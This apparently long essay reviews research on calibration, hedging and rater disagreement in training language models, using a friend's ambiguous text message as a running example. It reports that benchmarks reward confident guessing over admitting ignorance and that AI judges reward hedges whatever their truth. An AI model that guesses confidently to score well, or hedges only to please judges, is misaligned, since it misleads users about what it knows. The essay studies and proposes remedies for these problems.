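*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students sitting an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a student who doesn't know the answer should guess. The paper reports that one model, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under the exam's scoring rules, guessing was sensible, because a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none.

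Under this kind of grading, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at graded this way. The tenth gave some credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented facts. A developer tuning for these tests will therefore prefer a model that guesses over an otherwise identical model that admits doubt.

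Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold, $t$, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A mistake costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at 0.9. A model that is 80 percent sure can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering at the 0.75 threshold and to lose 1 point by answering at 0.9. The rule also discourages needless caution, since a model that declined at 0.75 would give up those 0.2 points.

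This scheme needs an answer key. For messages like Sam's, a developer could build one by collecting texts whose senders later said how they had felt. A key would be harder to build for Wordsworth's poem, and if both readings of its ending are good, "I don't know" is the wrong response to reward. Kalai and colleagues accept that ambiguity falls outside their framework. In their example, a user who means landlines asks about phones and gets an answer about cellphones. Nobody could find the mistake from the question and answer alone. They also note that a model can signal doubt without saying "I don't know", such as by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question.

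### Asking for several readings

The simplest way to get a hedged answer is to ask for one. Leah could ask the chatbot to list the plausible readings of Sam's text, the evidence for each, and what would distinguish them. She can do this without knowing which reading is correct, but a developer needs some standard for judging the list.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides such a standard with AmbiEnt, a benchmark of 1,645 sentence pairs, about a third of them ambiguous. Linguistics students and the researchers wrote out the separate meanings of each ambiguous pair. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news. When nine raters compared this sentence with the claim that the cat was not hit, two thought it contradicted the claim and seven thought it left the question open. After the researchers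 replaced "I'm afraid" with "I'm worried", all nine said the question was open. With "I'm sorry to share that" instead, all nine saw a contradiction. Across the ambiguous pairs, such rewording raised agreement beyond chance from 0.12 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect.

Raters in this experiment judged only whether the sentence could have a given meaning and what would follow if it did, so they never had to decide what the speaker meant. A developer could ask the same two questions about Sam's text. The first question is a weak test by itself, because raters accepted 96.7 percent of the genuine readings but also 46.7 percent of the decoys, which were loose paraphrases made by translating the sentence into Yoruba and back.

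When GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote out the meanings, raters judged it correct on 32 percent of a sample, against about 90 percent for AmbiEnt's own answers. Models sometimes took the shortcut of asserting something in one version and denying it in the other. For example, "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" leaves unclear whether following his dreams is her advice or his reason for ignoring it. ChatGPT added "and therefore does follow his dreams" to one version and "does not" to the other. In Leah's case, the equivalent would be "Sam is annoyed, or he isn't."

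Newer models are much better at finding ambiguities when someone tells them to look. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), researchers hid three kinds of ambiguity in each business task and told models to find exactly three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was correct on 92 percent of the kinds it named, and GPT-5.1 on 88 percent. Without a warning, models tend to pick one meaning. When *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two open models on ambiguous requests, they tried to answer immediately and often assumed the wrong meaning.

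Models may have information about ambiguity that they don't use. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. In *Trick or Neat* (2025), models did poorly when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous, although simple probes of their internal activity detected ambiguity reliably. The probes may have succeeded partly because the models had memorised some of the sentences.

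Telling models to look for ambiguity can also make them report it too often. When *Correct-Detect* (2025) told models to watch for pronouns that could refer to either of two people, OpenAI's o3 caught 73 to 84 percent of them, depending on the prompt. But it correctly answered only 36 to 42 percent of the questions where the pronoun was clear.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, tried to train a model to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. In one of their examples, a passage names several states that held Silesia. The user asks about Bohemia, then asks, "What other state ruled it?" The model should list each interpretation with its answer, such as the state before Bohemia or the one after it. On ambiguous questions, the reward was the share of the known valid answers that the model included. On clear questions, it was the share of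 the model's answers that were valid, so adding one invalid answer to a correct one halved the reward.

After training, a small model found 78 percent of the valid answers to ambiguous questions in conversations, up from 62 percent. On clear questions, the share of its answers that were valid stayed at 41 percent. On clear requests for database searches, where a computer can run each answer and compare the results, that share rose from 19 to 75 percent. Questions about Sam are more like the ones in conversations, because a computer can't check the answers.

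This training needs a set of valid answers for each question, but nobody has to say which one the user meant. Saparina and Lapata point out that disagreement between raters can supply the set. A developer could ask many people how they read Sam's text and reward a chatbot for covering their readings, though the chatbot would get no reward for a good reading that none of them thought of.

### Asking for a number and asking again

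A list of readings doesn't show how likely each one is. Leah can ask the chatbot for a probability without an answer key, but checking whether such probabilities are reliable requires one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that a small model's probabilities were unreliable. After ordinary reinforcement learning, its expected calibration error was 0.37 on questions that required combining several facts. Telling it to think through its uncertainty first lowered the error only to 0.34.

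Another approach ignores what the model says about its confidence and measures how often it agrees with itself. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* asks a model the same question $K$ more times and counts the answers that contradict its first statement:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{contradicting answers}}{K}.$$

If the chatbot first says that Sam is annoyed and 3 of 10 further answers contradict this, its confidence is 0.7.

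This method needs no answer key, but it measures how consistent a model's answers are, not how strong the evidence is. Training can make a model repeat itself. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) collected 30 answers to each medical question from a model trained in the ordinary way to give one correct answer. It offered about four different diagnoses on average, while a model trained to list several offered about eight. Saparina and Lapata likewise found that repeated sampling did not recover the different interpretations of ambiguous questions. Getting the same answer repeatedly is therefore poor evidence that Sam's text has only one plausible reading. Disagreement among the answers is more useful, because a chatbot that keeps changing its interpretation of the text shouldn't sound certain.

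### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed what the model earns during training. The model gives an answer and a confidence, $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The first term rewards correct answers and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

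$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model does best by reporting its real chance of being right, which makes the last term zero, and by choosing the answer with the highest $p$, so it never has to trade accuracy for calibration.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the developer subtracted the logarithmic loss instead, a model that had an even chance of being right and said so would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. It could do better by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

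Damani and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers depended on two paragraphs mixed in with several irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. They also tested the model on six other question sets it had not trained on.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other question sets |
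|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In a separate experiment on mathematics, the Brier term cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the model also sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. So we can't assume that a chatbot trained this way on trivia would be well calibrated about Sam.

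The reward depends on $c$, so this method needs an answer key. For text messages, the key could come from senders' later accounts of what they meant. It could also come from raters' judgments, but the model would then learn to predict how people read a message rather than what the sender meant. If a poem supports two readings equally well, $c$ has no single value for either reading.

Puri and colleagues extended the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. Their model might respond to a list of symptoms with tuberculosis at 40 percent, pneumonia at 30 and bronchitis at 30. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could count as correct, the calibration error for the first diagnosis was only 0.01. But the first diagnosis was right 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a model trained to give just one.

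The method did worse on questions with missing paragraphs, each of which had one right answer. The model's three guesses included that answer less than 30 percent of the time, yet its confidences in them tended to add up to 100 percent. This would be a serious fault in interpretation. If a chatbot gives three readings of Sam's text 50, 30 and 20 percent, it assigns no probability to a fourth, such as that Sam was busy and typed the shortest reply he could.

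### Choosing words that readers take as intended

People usually write "probably" instead of "60 percent", so a chatbot's calibration also depends on how readers interpret its words. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judged a text by the predictions readers made from it. Their model wrote a paragraph on a topic. A reader then received a related question and divided 100 percent among the possible answers, based only on the paragraph. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. The reward was −0.51 if the reader gave that answer 60 percent, but −3.00 if a confident falsehood led the reader to give it only 5 percent.

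Band and colleagues first taught a model to express doubt. They had it write many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model merged these into one summary, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it had appeared. They trained the first model on these summaries, and then on forecasts made by a third model that stood in for human readers. When real people read the resulting model's output, their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of people who read a version trained only for factual accuracy, and much better calibrated.

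The training also improved calibration when the model wrote biographies, a task it wasn't trained on. But the evaluation excluded subjective claims from scoring, which would have removed most interpretations. Band and colleagues also attribute some of the gain in accuracy to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. A chatbot could likewise lower its risk of being wrong about Sam by telling Leah only that he "has some feelings about Saturday".

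Band's method needs questions with known answers. For Sam's text, the question could be about something Leah will soon observe, such as whether he accepts if she offers to paint on Sunday. A developer could then score the chatbot's reply by how well it helped people like Leah predict the outcome. There are fewer events to predict with a poem, although a reader could predict how a panel of critics would split.

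Developers can also correct the wording after a model has written its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a lexicon of hedges. The researchers inserted each phrase into statements that nobody can verify, had AI evaluators rate how confident the results sounded, and recorded the average rating and how much the ratings varied. To correct an answer, their system estimates how confident it sounds, adjusts that estimate using earlier answers marked right or wrong, and has a model rewrite the answer with phrases from the lexicon that match the new estimate. If answers that sound 90 percent sure are right only 60 percent of the time, "clearly" might become "probably". Calibration improved by up to 58 percent across five models and three benchmarks. The ratings came from AI systems, so people may hear some of these phrases differently.

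Building the lexicon requires no answer key, so it could also cover words about motives and poems. The adjustment step does require one, so for interpretive claims a developer might ask experts how strongly the evidence supports each of a few hundred readings and adjust the wording to match their judgments.

A hedge could still be useful if a model used it in an unusual sense, as long as the model used it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 datasets. It measured each model's confidence by repeated sampling, then calculated the average for each hedge over all the sentences in which the model used it. This method also requires no answer key.

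The meanings of hedges changed from one task to another. For GPT-5, the average confidence associated with a hedge predicted the model's confidence to within 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset, but only to within 0.26 on questions from a different one. Most hedges also had similar averages, so the choice between them conveyed little. Much of the apparent stability in how models ranked their phrases came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Leah could learn something from whether such a model hedged, but little from whether it wrote "perhaps" or "probably".

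### When models hedge too much

Training on preferences can teach a model to hedge too much as well as too little. Developers commonly use another AI model to judge which of two answers is better. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images and often describe things that aren't there. Liang and colleagues took 96 answers, changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". The claims stayed the same, but the average scores from three judges, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, rose by about 0.2 points from a little over 2. Because the hedges and openings were added together, the result doesn't show how much the hedges contributed.

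In a large set of answer pairs compared by AI judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges as before and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often.

Some of this extra hedging may have been appropriate, because the judges had flagged more than half of the model's original answers for describing things that weren't in the image. But if a judge rewards "appears to be" whether or not the claim that follows is true, the model won't learn when to use it.

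Liang and colleagues replaced the judge's preference with a measure of evidence. They identified internal features that respond to the same thing in pictures and in words, such as a zebra. They scored each answer by the share of its active features that the image had also activated, leaving out features that respond to hedging. Training on this score reduced false descriptions more than training on the judges' preferences did, and it needed no answer key. This method would be hard to apply to Sam's text, because annoyance isn't visible in four or five words the way a zebra is in a photograph.

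Readers can interpret even a well-chosen hedge differently. If half of a chatbot's users take "perhaps" to mean 30 percent and half take it to mean 70, the average is 50, even though no user understood it that way. Stating a number avoids this problem, although Yeh and colleagues note that people find numerical probabilities hard to reason with. The human readers in Band's experiment made good use of hedges that varied with how likely each claim was to be true. If a chatbot says "perhaps" about everything, its hedges don't help readers tell which claims are more likely to be true.

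### Three answers about Sam's text

The chatbot could give Leah a flat claim, "Sam is annoyed with you." It could add a hedge, "Perhaps Sam is annoyed with you." Or it could name rival readings and say what would tell them apart:

> Sam may be annoyed, since people often write "do what you want" when they've given up arguing. Or he may just be leaving the decision to you. If he's usually this blunt, you can't infer much from the text, but if he's normally chatty, he's more likely to be annoyed. You could offer to paint on Sunday and see how he responds.

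Some invented figures show how much each answer helps. Suppose 60 percent of people who send such a text later say they were annoyed. The figure is 30 percent among people who are always blunt and 90 percent among chatty people, and the two groups are equally common. Leah knows which kind of person Sam is but won't think to use this unless the chatbot brings it up.

| Answer | Leah's estimate that Sam is annoyed | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
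|---|---|---|
| Flat claim | 95% | 0.36 |
| With "perhaps" | 50% | 0.25 |
| Rival readings and how to tell them apart | 30% if Sam is always blunt, 90% if he is chatty | 0.15 |

Adding "perhaps" to the flat claim removes most of its harm. Someone who knew nothing about Sam's habits could score 0.24 at best, by saying 60 percent. But the hedge still leaves Leah with only one explanation. Yuan and colleagues often found this pattern in chatbots' advice. The longer answer does better because it shows her which of the things she already knows about Sam matter.

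Band's reward would favour the longer answer over a bare "60 percent" because it scores the predictions Leah then makes, whereas Damani's scores only the confidence the chatbot states.

The longer answer suits this text because the words fit both readings. If Sam had written, "Fine, do what you want! The kitchen can wait, have a great time," the chatbot should simply tell Leah that he doesn't seem to mind.

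## Rater disagreement in the training of reward models

Suppose a developer shows 100 raters Sam's text to Leah ("Fine, do what you want") and two answers to her question about what he meant. One says flatly that Sam is annoyed. The other says he may be annoyed or may just be leaving the decision to her, and asks how he usually writes. Sixty raters prefer the first answer and forty prefer the second. The developer has to turn these votes into a reward for the chatbot. The votes record which answer raters preferred, so a 60 percent share doesn't mean there is a 60 percent chance that Sam is annoyed.

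### From votes to a reward

Many reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Each answer has a score, $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts that 88 percent of raters will choose A.

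Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Let A be the flat answer about Sam. If the developer keeps all 100 votes, the best fit predicts that 60 percent of raters prefer A, which requires a gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

Developers often keep only the majority label, "A is better". As with temperature scaling, the loss then keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in that label, so training pushes the two answers' scores apart without limit. In practice the gap stays finite because developers stop training at some point and the same model has to score many other answers. But the label no longer distinguishes a pair that split raters 60 to 40 from one on which they all agreed.

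### How a small lead becomes a one-sided chatbot

Keeping every vote doesn't guarantee a balanced chatbot. During reinforcement learning, developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot moves away from the model it started as. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the chatbot that does best under this rule chooses between the two answers with odds of

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta},$$

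where $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability of giving an answer and $\pi$ is the trained chatbot's. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and $\beta$ is 0.1. The 60–40 vote then produces odds of

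$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$$

to 1, so the chatbot gives the flat answer about 98 percent of the time. The reward model has represented the raters perfectly, yet the chatbot almost never gives the answer that forty of them preferred. An 80–20 vote would produce odds of more than a million to one.

Real training may stop before it reaches these odds, but the loss of variety is noticeable. When Slocum and colleagues asked for short stories about a doctor and a relative, a model trained on preferences in a standard way kept giving the doctor the same name. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the general problem "preference collapse" and adds a bonus for varied output to the reward. Slocum and colleagues similarly give variety its own weight, separate from the penalty for leaving the starting model. With an even-handed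 starting model, one setting would make the chatbot's answers split 60 to 40, like the votes.

Leah would gain little from this, because she sees only one answer. A chatbot that told 60 percent of users "he's annoyed" and 40 percent "he's fine" would match a group of raters who split the same way, but every user would get an overconfident claim instead of an answer that admits uncertainty.

Matching the votes can also preserve raters' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues got their best results from a setting between the standard method and a proportional one, and they suggest that noise in the votes may be one reason. Raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in the study's dataset, and if much of that was random error, exaggerating the majority's lead would help remove it. Whether a developer should preserve a disagreement therefore depends on its cause.

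### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for causes of rater disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs for which no rater had more than a slight preference.

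The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Disagreement over a single pair can have several causes. This table leaves out disagreements about when and how a chatbot should refuse a request.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request that allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
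| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

Most of the disagreements came from taste or unclear requests. For example, when a user told two models to pretend to be a database server, one described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. Raters could reasonably prefer either. Sorting the disagreements by cause also required judgement, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same examples.

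Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset. The models scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every vote. The calculation for the 60–40 vote predicts a smaller gap when raters disagree, but it assumes that the model can distinguish the pairs that divide people. A model that can't will give a divisive pair much the same gap as similar pairs on which raters agreed.

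A small gap wouldn't be a clear warning anyway, because, like the even split over the parachute caption, it could come from undecided raters or from two opposed groups.

AI judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, an AI judge declared a winner in 73.8 percent of the pairs that divided people and 73.1 percent of the pairs where people agreed on the better answer. When requests were unclear, it scored answers that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, but requests for clarification only 6.94. In six unclear cases from another benchmark, one of the models asked the user to clarify, and it lost five. A developer who relied on such a judge could train a chatbot to list motives for Sam's text but not to ask how he usually writes, even though the answer might settle the question.

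### Context that the votes leave out

Raters may also disagree because they know or imagine different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is not given to the reward model. Its example is a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users vote on whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

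Suppose the 80 richer users in a group of 100 each lose 1 point of benefit by reading about the grant, while the 20 poorer users each gain 20. Mentioning the grant would add 400 points in total and take away 80, but it would lose the vote 80 to 20. A warning that a former partner may be following the user could lose in the same way if few raters had ever needed one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, since a vote doesn't record how much the choice matters to the voter.

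They also proved what the Bradley-Terry method does with such votes. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, it ranks the answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the others. Suppose there are three answers about Sam, "annoyed", "relaxed" and "could be either", and 100 raters rank them like this:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
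|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Annoyed | Could be either | Relaxed |
| 35 | Relaxed | Could be either | Annoyed |
| 20 | Could be either | Relaxed | Annoyed |

"Could be either" beats "annoyed" by 55 to 45 and "relaxed" by 65 to 35, so its average share is 60 percent. The other two average 45 percent each. "Could be either" therefore earns the highest reward, even though only 20 raters put it first. If the developer had never included it, "relaxed" would have beaten "annoyed" by 55 to 45, and the chatbot would have learned to give that answer without qualification. A standard reward model can therefore favour an open answer, but only if raters see one and enough of them accept it as a second choice. Under this voting rule, raters may also be able to help their favourite answer by misreporting their preferences.

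### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, each answer has an average score, $\mu$, and a standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how widely raters' scores spread around it. The probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

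where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If A's average is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 76 percent of raters will prefer A. If both are 3, it predicts only 59 percent. A close vote can therefore come from answers of similar average quality or from answers whose quality raters dispute.

One test of this idea used a dataset in which half the votes were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. The reward model's training data did not show which question each rater had answered. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A distributional model that ranked answers by the low end of their range of predicted scores did so for 13 percent, while its accuracy at recognising helpful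 answers fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

Judging answers about Sam's text by the low end of their ratings would favour one that few raters strongly dislike, perhaps the one with two motives. But it would also count against an unwelcome answer that the evidence supports, if some raters hated hearing it.

Zhang and colleagues improved the method by using more of the raters' feedback, including ties and how strongly they preferred an answer. Their best model for HelpSteer2 predicted what share of raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and flagged the answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 were likely. To test such flags, they measured how often a model ranked a divisive pair as more divisive than a pair on which raters agreed. Their model scored 0.65, compared with 0.49 for the best single-score model and 0.5 for guessing, but a score of 0.65 still means many wrong flags. Their model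 also chose the answer that raters preferred slightly less often than the best single-score model did, 65.9 percent of the time against 68.3.

Pairwise votes alone can't determine the spread. If every average and standard deviation doubled, the formula would predict the same votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale by adding two rough labels for each answer, one for whether it is at least acceptable and one for whether it is good. If the thresholds for these labels are 0 and 1, an answer that 84 percent of judgements call acceptable and 50 percent call good has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69 percent call it acceptable and 50 percent still call it good, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 2.

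In one comparison using MultiPref, these labels raised a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 73 percent to between 78 and 82 percent. But the labels came from other AI models, so some of the improvement may come from those models' information about answer quality rather than from a better estimate of human disagreement.

An average and a standard deviation also describe a single peak, with most raters near the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that human ratings often form separate clusters, and trained a model that can predict a distribution of scores with several peaks. It predicted several peaks more often for answers that divided raters. Such a model could distinguish two opposed groups from one undecided group, but it wouldn't show whether the groups disagreed about Sam or about how long an answer should be.

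### Inferring one true label

When disagreement comes from error, a developer may want to recover the right answer instead of preserving the split. One method comes from medical records, where Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patient's true response. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it, the method uses the current error rates to estimate how likely each label is to be true, then uses those estimates to update the error rates, and repeats until the estimates converge.

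Suppose raters are checking whether an answer quotes Sam's text correctly, and half of all answers do. Two raters who are right 60 percent of the time say yes. A third, who is right 90 percent of the time, says no. The probability that the quotation is correct is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.2,$$

so the method sides with the one careful rater against the majority.

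This method works well for quotations because each one is either correct or not. But if 40 critics consistently read poems differently from 60 others, it would treat the minority's readings as a pattern of errors. *NUTMEG* (2025) addresses this by estimating how competent each rater is while allowing each group of raters to have its own labels. It can then remove careless votes and keep a group's shared view.

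The standard method also assumes that, once the true label is fixed, one rater's mistakes don't make another's more likely. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that AI judges often violate this assumption because they share training data and prompts. If five judges all treat "Fine" as a sign of anger for that reason, their agreement adds little evidence. *AGORA* (2026) notes that sorting quality into a few fixed classes gives the method the wrong model when quality varies by degrees, as support for a reading usually does.

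### Choosing whose votes count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer decide openly which raters a system should follow. The model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws jurors who fit the description, predicts their votes and combines the results. It also shows who is likely to dissent, which a report of "40 percent disagree" leaves out.

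Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and using these juries changed 14 percent of the system's decisions. This shows that the choice of raters can affect the outcome, but not that the new decisions were more accurate. The method suits questions like which insults a community should remove, where the people affected have a claim to be heard. It is less useful to Leah because no juror knows Sam, even if the jury represents many kinds of people.

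### Keeping more than one answer

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small group of them. If 60 percent of raters prefer the flat answer about Sam, models with 60 percent of the group's total weight should prefer it too. The method doesn't require information about who the raters were. It trains one model, then trains each new model on the votes that the group still predicts badly.

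On four datasets, groups of two to four models matched the votes better than any single model that always sided with one answer. This is a weak test, because a Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote can also predict a 60–40 split. The main advantage of a group is that a developer can train a separate chatbot on each model's reward, then show all the chatbots' answers, merge them, let the user choose one, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. For Sam's text, only the first two options would reliably show Leah both motives. Halpern and colleagues caution that a neutral answer may be better on highly contested issues.

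Another approach is to let raters accept more than one answer. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged separately whether each of three answers to a question was acceptable. The date of Malaysia's independence, for example, could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when the federation of Malaysia was formed. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 questions, and for 79 percent of the questions, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three.

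This percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65 percent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the questions would have passed the same test. The voting format is still useful because it lets raters say when they think Sam's text allows two readings.

A developer can also reward a model for including several views in one answer. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models this way in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. Their reward depends mainly on how many views from a reference list an answer covers, and it discourages repetition. After training, one model's average coverage score was 46.7 out of 100, compared with 27.2 for the untrained version when it was asked for several views. A model trained this way could give Leah both readings at once, unlike a chatbot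 that varies its answers from user to user.

### One motive or two

The best way to handle the 60–40 vote about Sam depends on why the raters split. Some may have misread his text or clicked carelessly. Those raters would change their votes if they reread it, so the developer should correct or remove those votes. Dawid and Skene's method can help with checkable points, such as whether an answer quotes Sam correctly. If careless clicks were the only cause of the split, favouring the majority would also be reasonable.

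Other raters may have read carefully but disagreed because some imagined Sam as chatty and others as blunt. Leah could resolve that disagreement, so rather than preserve it, the developer should tell raters and the chatbot how Sam normally writes or, if that information is missing, reward the chatbot for asking. Raters should also see what happens after Leah replies, because if they compare only the first answers, they see that a question delays the conclusion but not that it leads to a better one.

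If raters with the same information still read the text both ways, the wording may be ambiguous. The developer can ask raters whether the text allows each reading and reward an answer that covers the readings most of them accept. A rater who thinks Sam is annoyed might still agree that he could be leaving the decision to Leah, but a forced choice between the two answers would not record that agreement.

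When raters disagree about values, someone has to decide how the chatbot should behave. Some raters may want it to take Leah's side, while others want it to be fair to Sam, who isn't there to explain himself. More facts about his text won't settle this. A jury or a published rule at least makes the choice visible, and users could control some of it themselves. But votes about whose side to take shouldn't change how likely the chatbot says it is that Sam is annoyed, because wanting to support Leah isn't evidence of his mood.

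Raters' preferences about length can also affect how many motives a chatbot mentions. Suppose 100 raters are evenly divided over which answer describes Sam's text better, but 60 of them choose the flat answer because it is shorter. With a single reward and a penalty weight of 0.1, that preference becomes odds of almost 58 to 1 against mentioning a second motive, so the chatbot sounds certain because raters like short answers. Zhang and colleagues note that raters as a group tend to favour longer answers, which might instead lead a chatbot to add motives just to fill space. To reduce these biases, raters could compare answers of equal length, and users could set the length they want.

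A developer can't tell which of these causes produced a vote from the vote alone or from the spread of a distributional reward. Chua and colleagues asked participants for a brief reason with each judgement, which gives a developer some initial evidence. The developer could also repeat the comparison, changing one thing at a time. A change in votes after raters reread the text suggests error, a change after they learn how Sam writes suggests missing context, and a change after the answers are made the same length suggests style.

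### Cost and competence

Asking more people more questions costs money, but some improvements are cheap. One randomly chosen rater's vote per pair can be enough to capture the overall split, just as one label per item can calibrate a model to the rater distribution. Finding out which pairs divide people takes more votes or a model that predicts disagreement. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a model is cheaper than collecting several votes on every pair, though their model's predictions are too unreliable to replace raters altogether. Each reward model in Halpern and colleagues' method needs another round of training, but the benefit of adding models tapered off after about six. A developer could ask raters detailed questions about their reasons for only a sample of interpretive requests, and skip those questions for arithmetic, where the answers would add little.

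A harder objection is that all these methods depend on who counts as a competent rater. Dawid and Skene's method estimates competence from the pattern of agreement, so it can rate people as skilled when they only share a habit. Using experts doesn't remove the difficulty, since Brooks and Bateson were both experts on poetry and their dispute is why a rule is needed. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove reward models with extreme preferences and still match the votes fairly well. They measure extremeness by how often a model disagrees with the raters as a whole, so removing the extreme models could exclude a prejudiced reading or an original one, such as Davies's theory that "She" is the poet's spirit.

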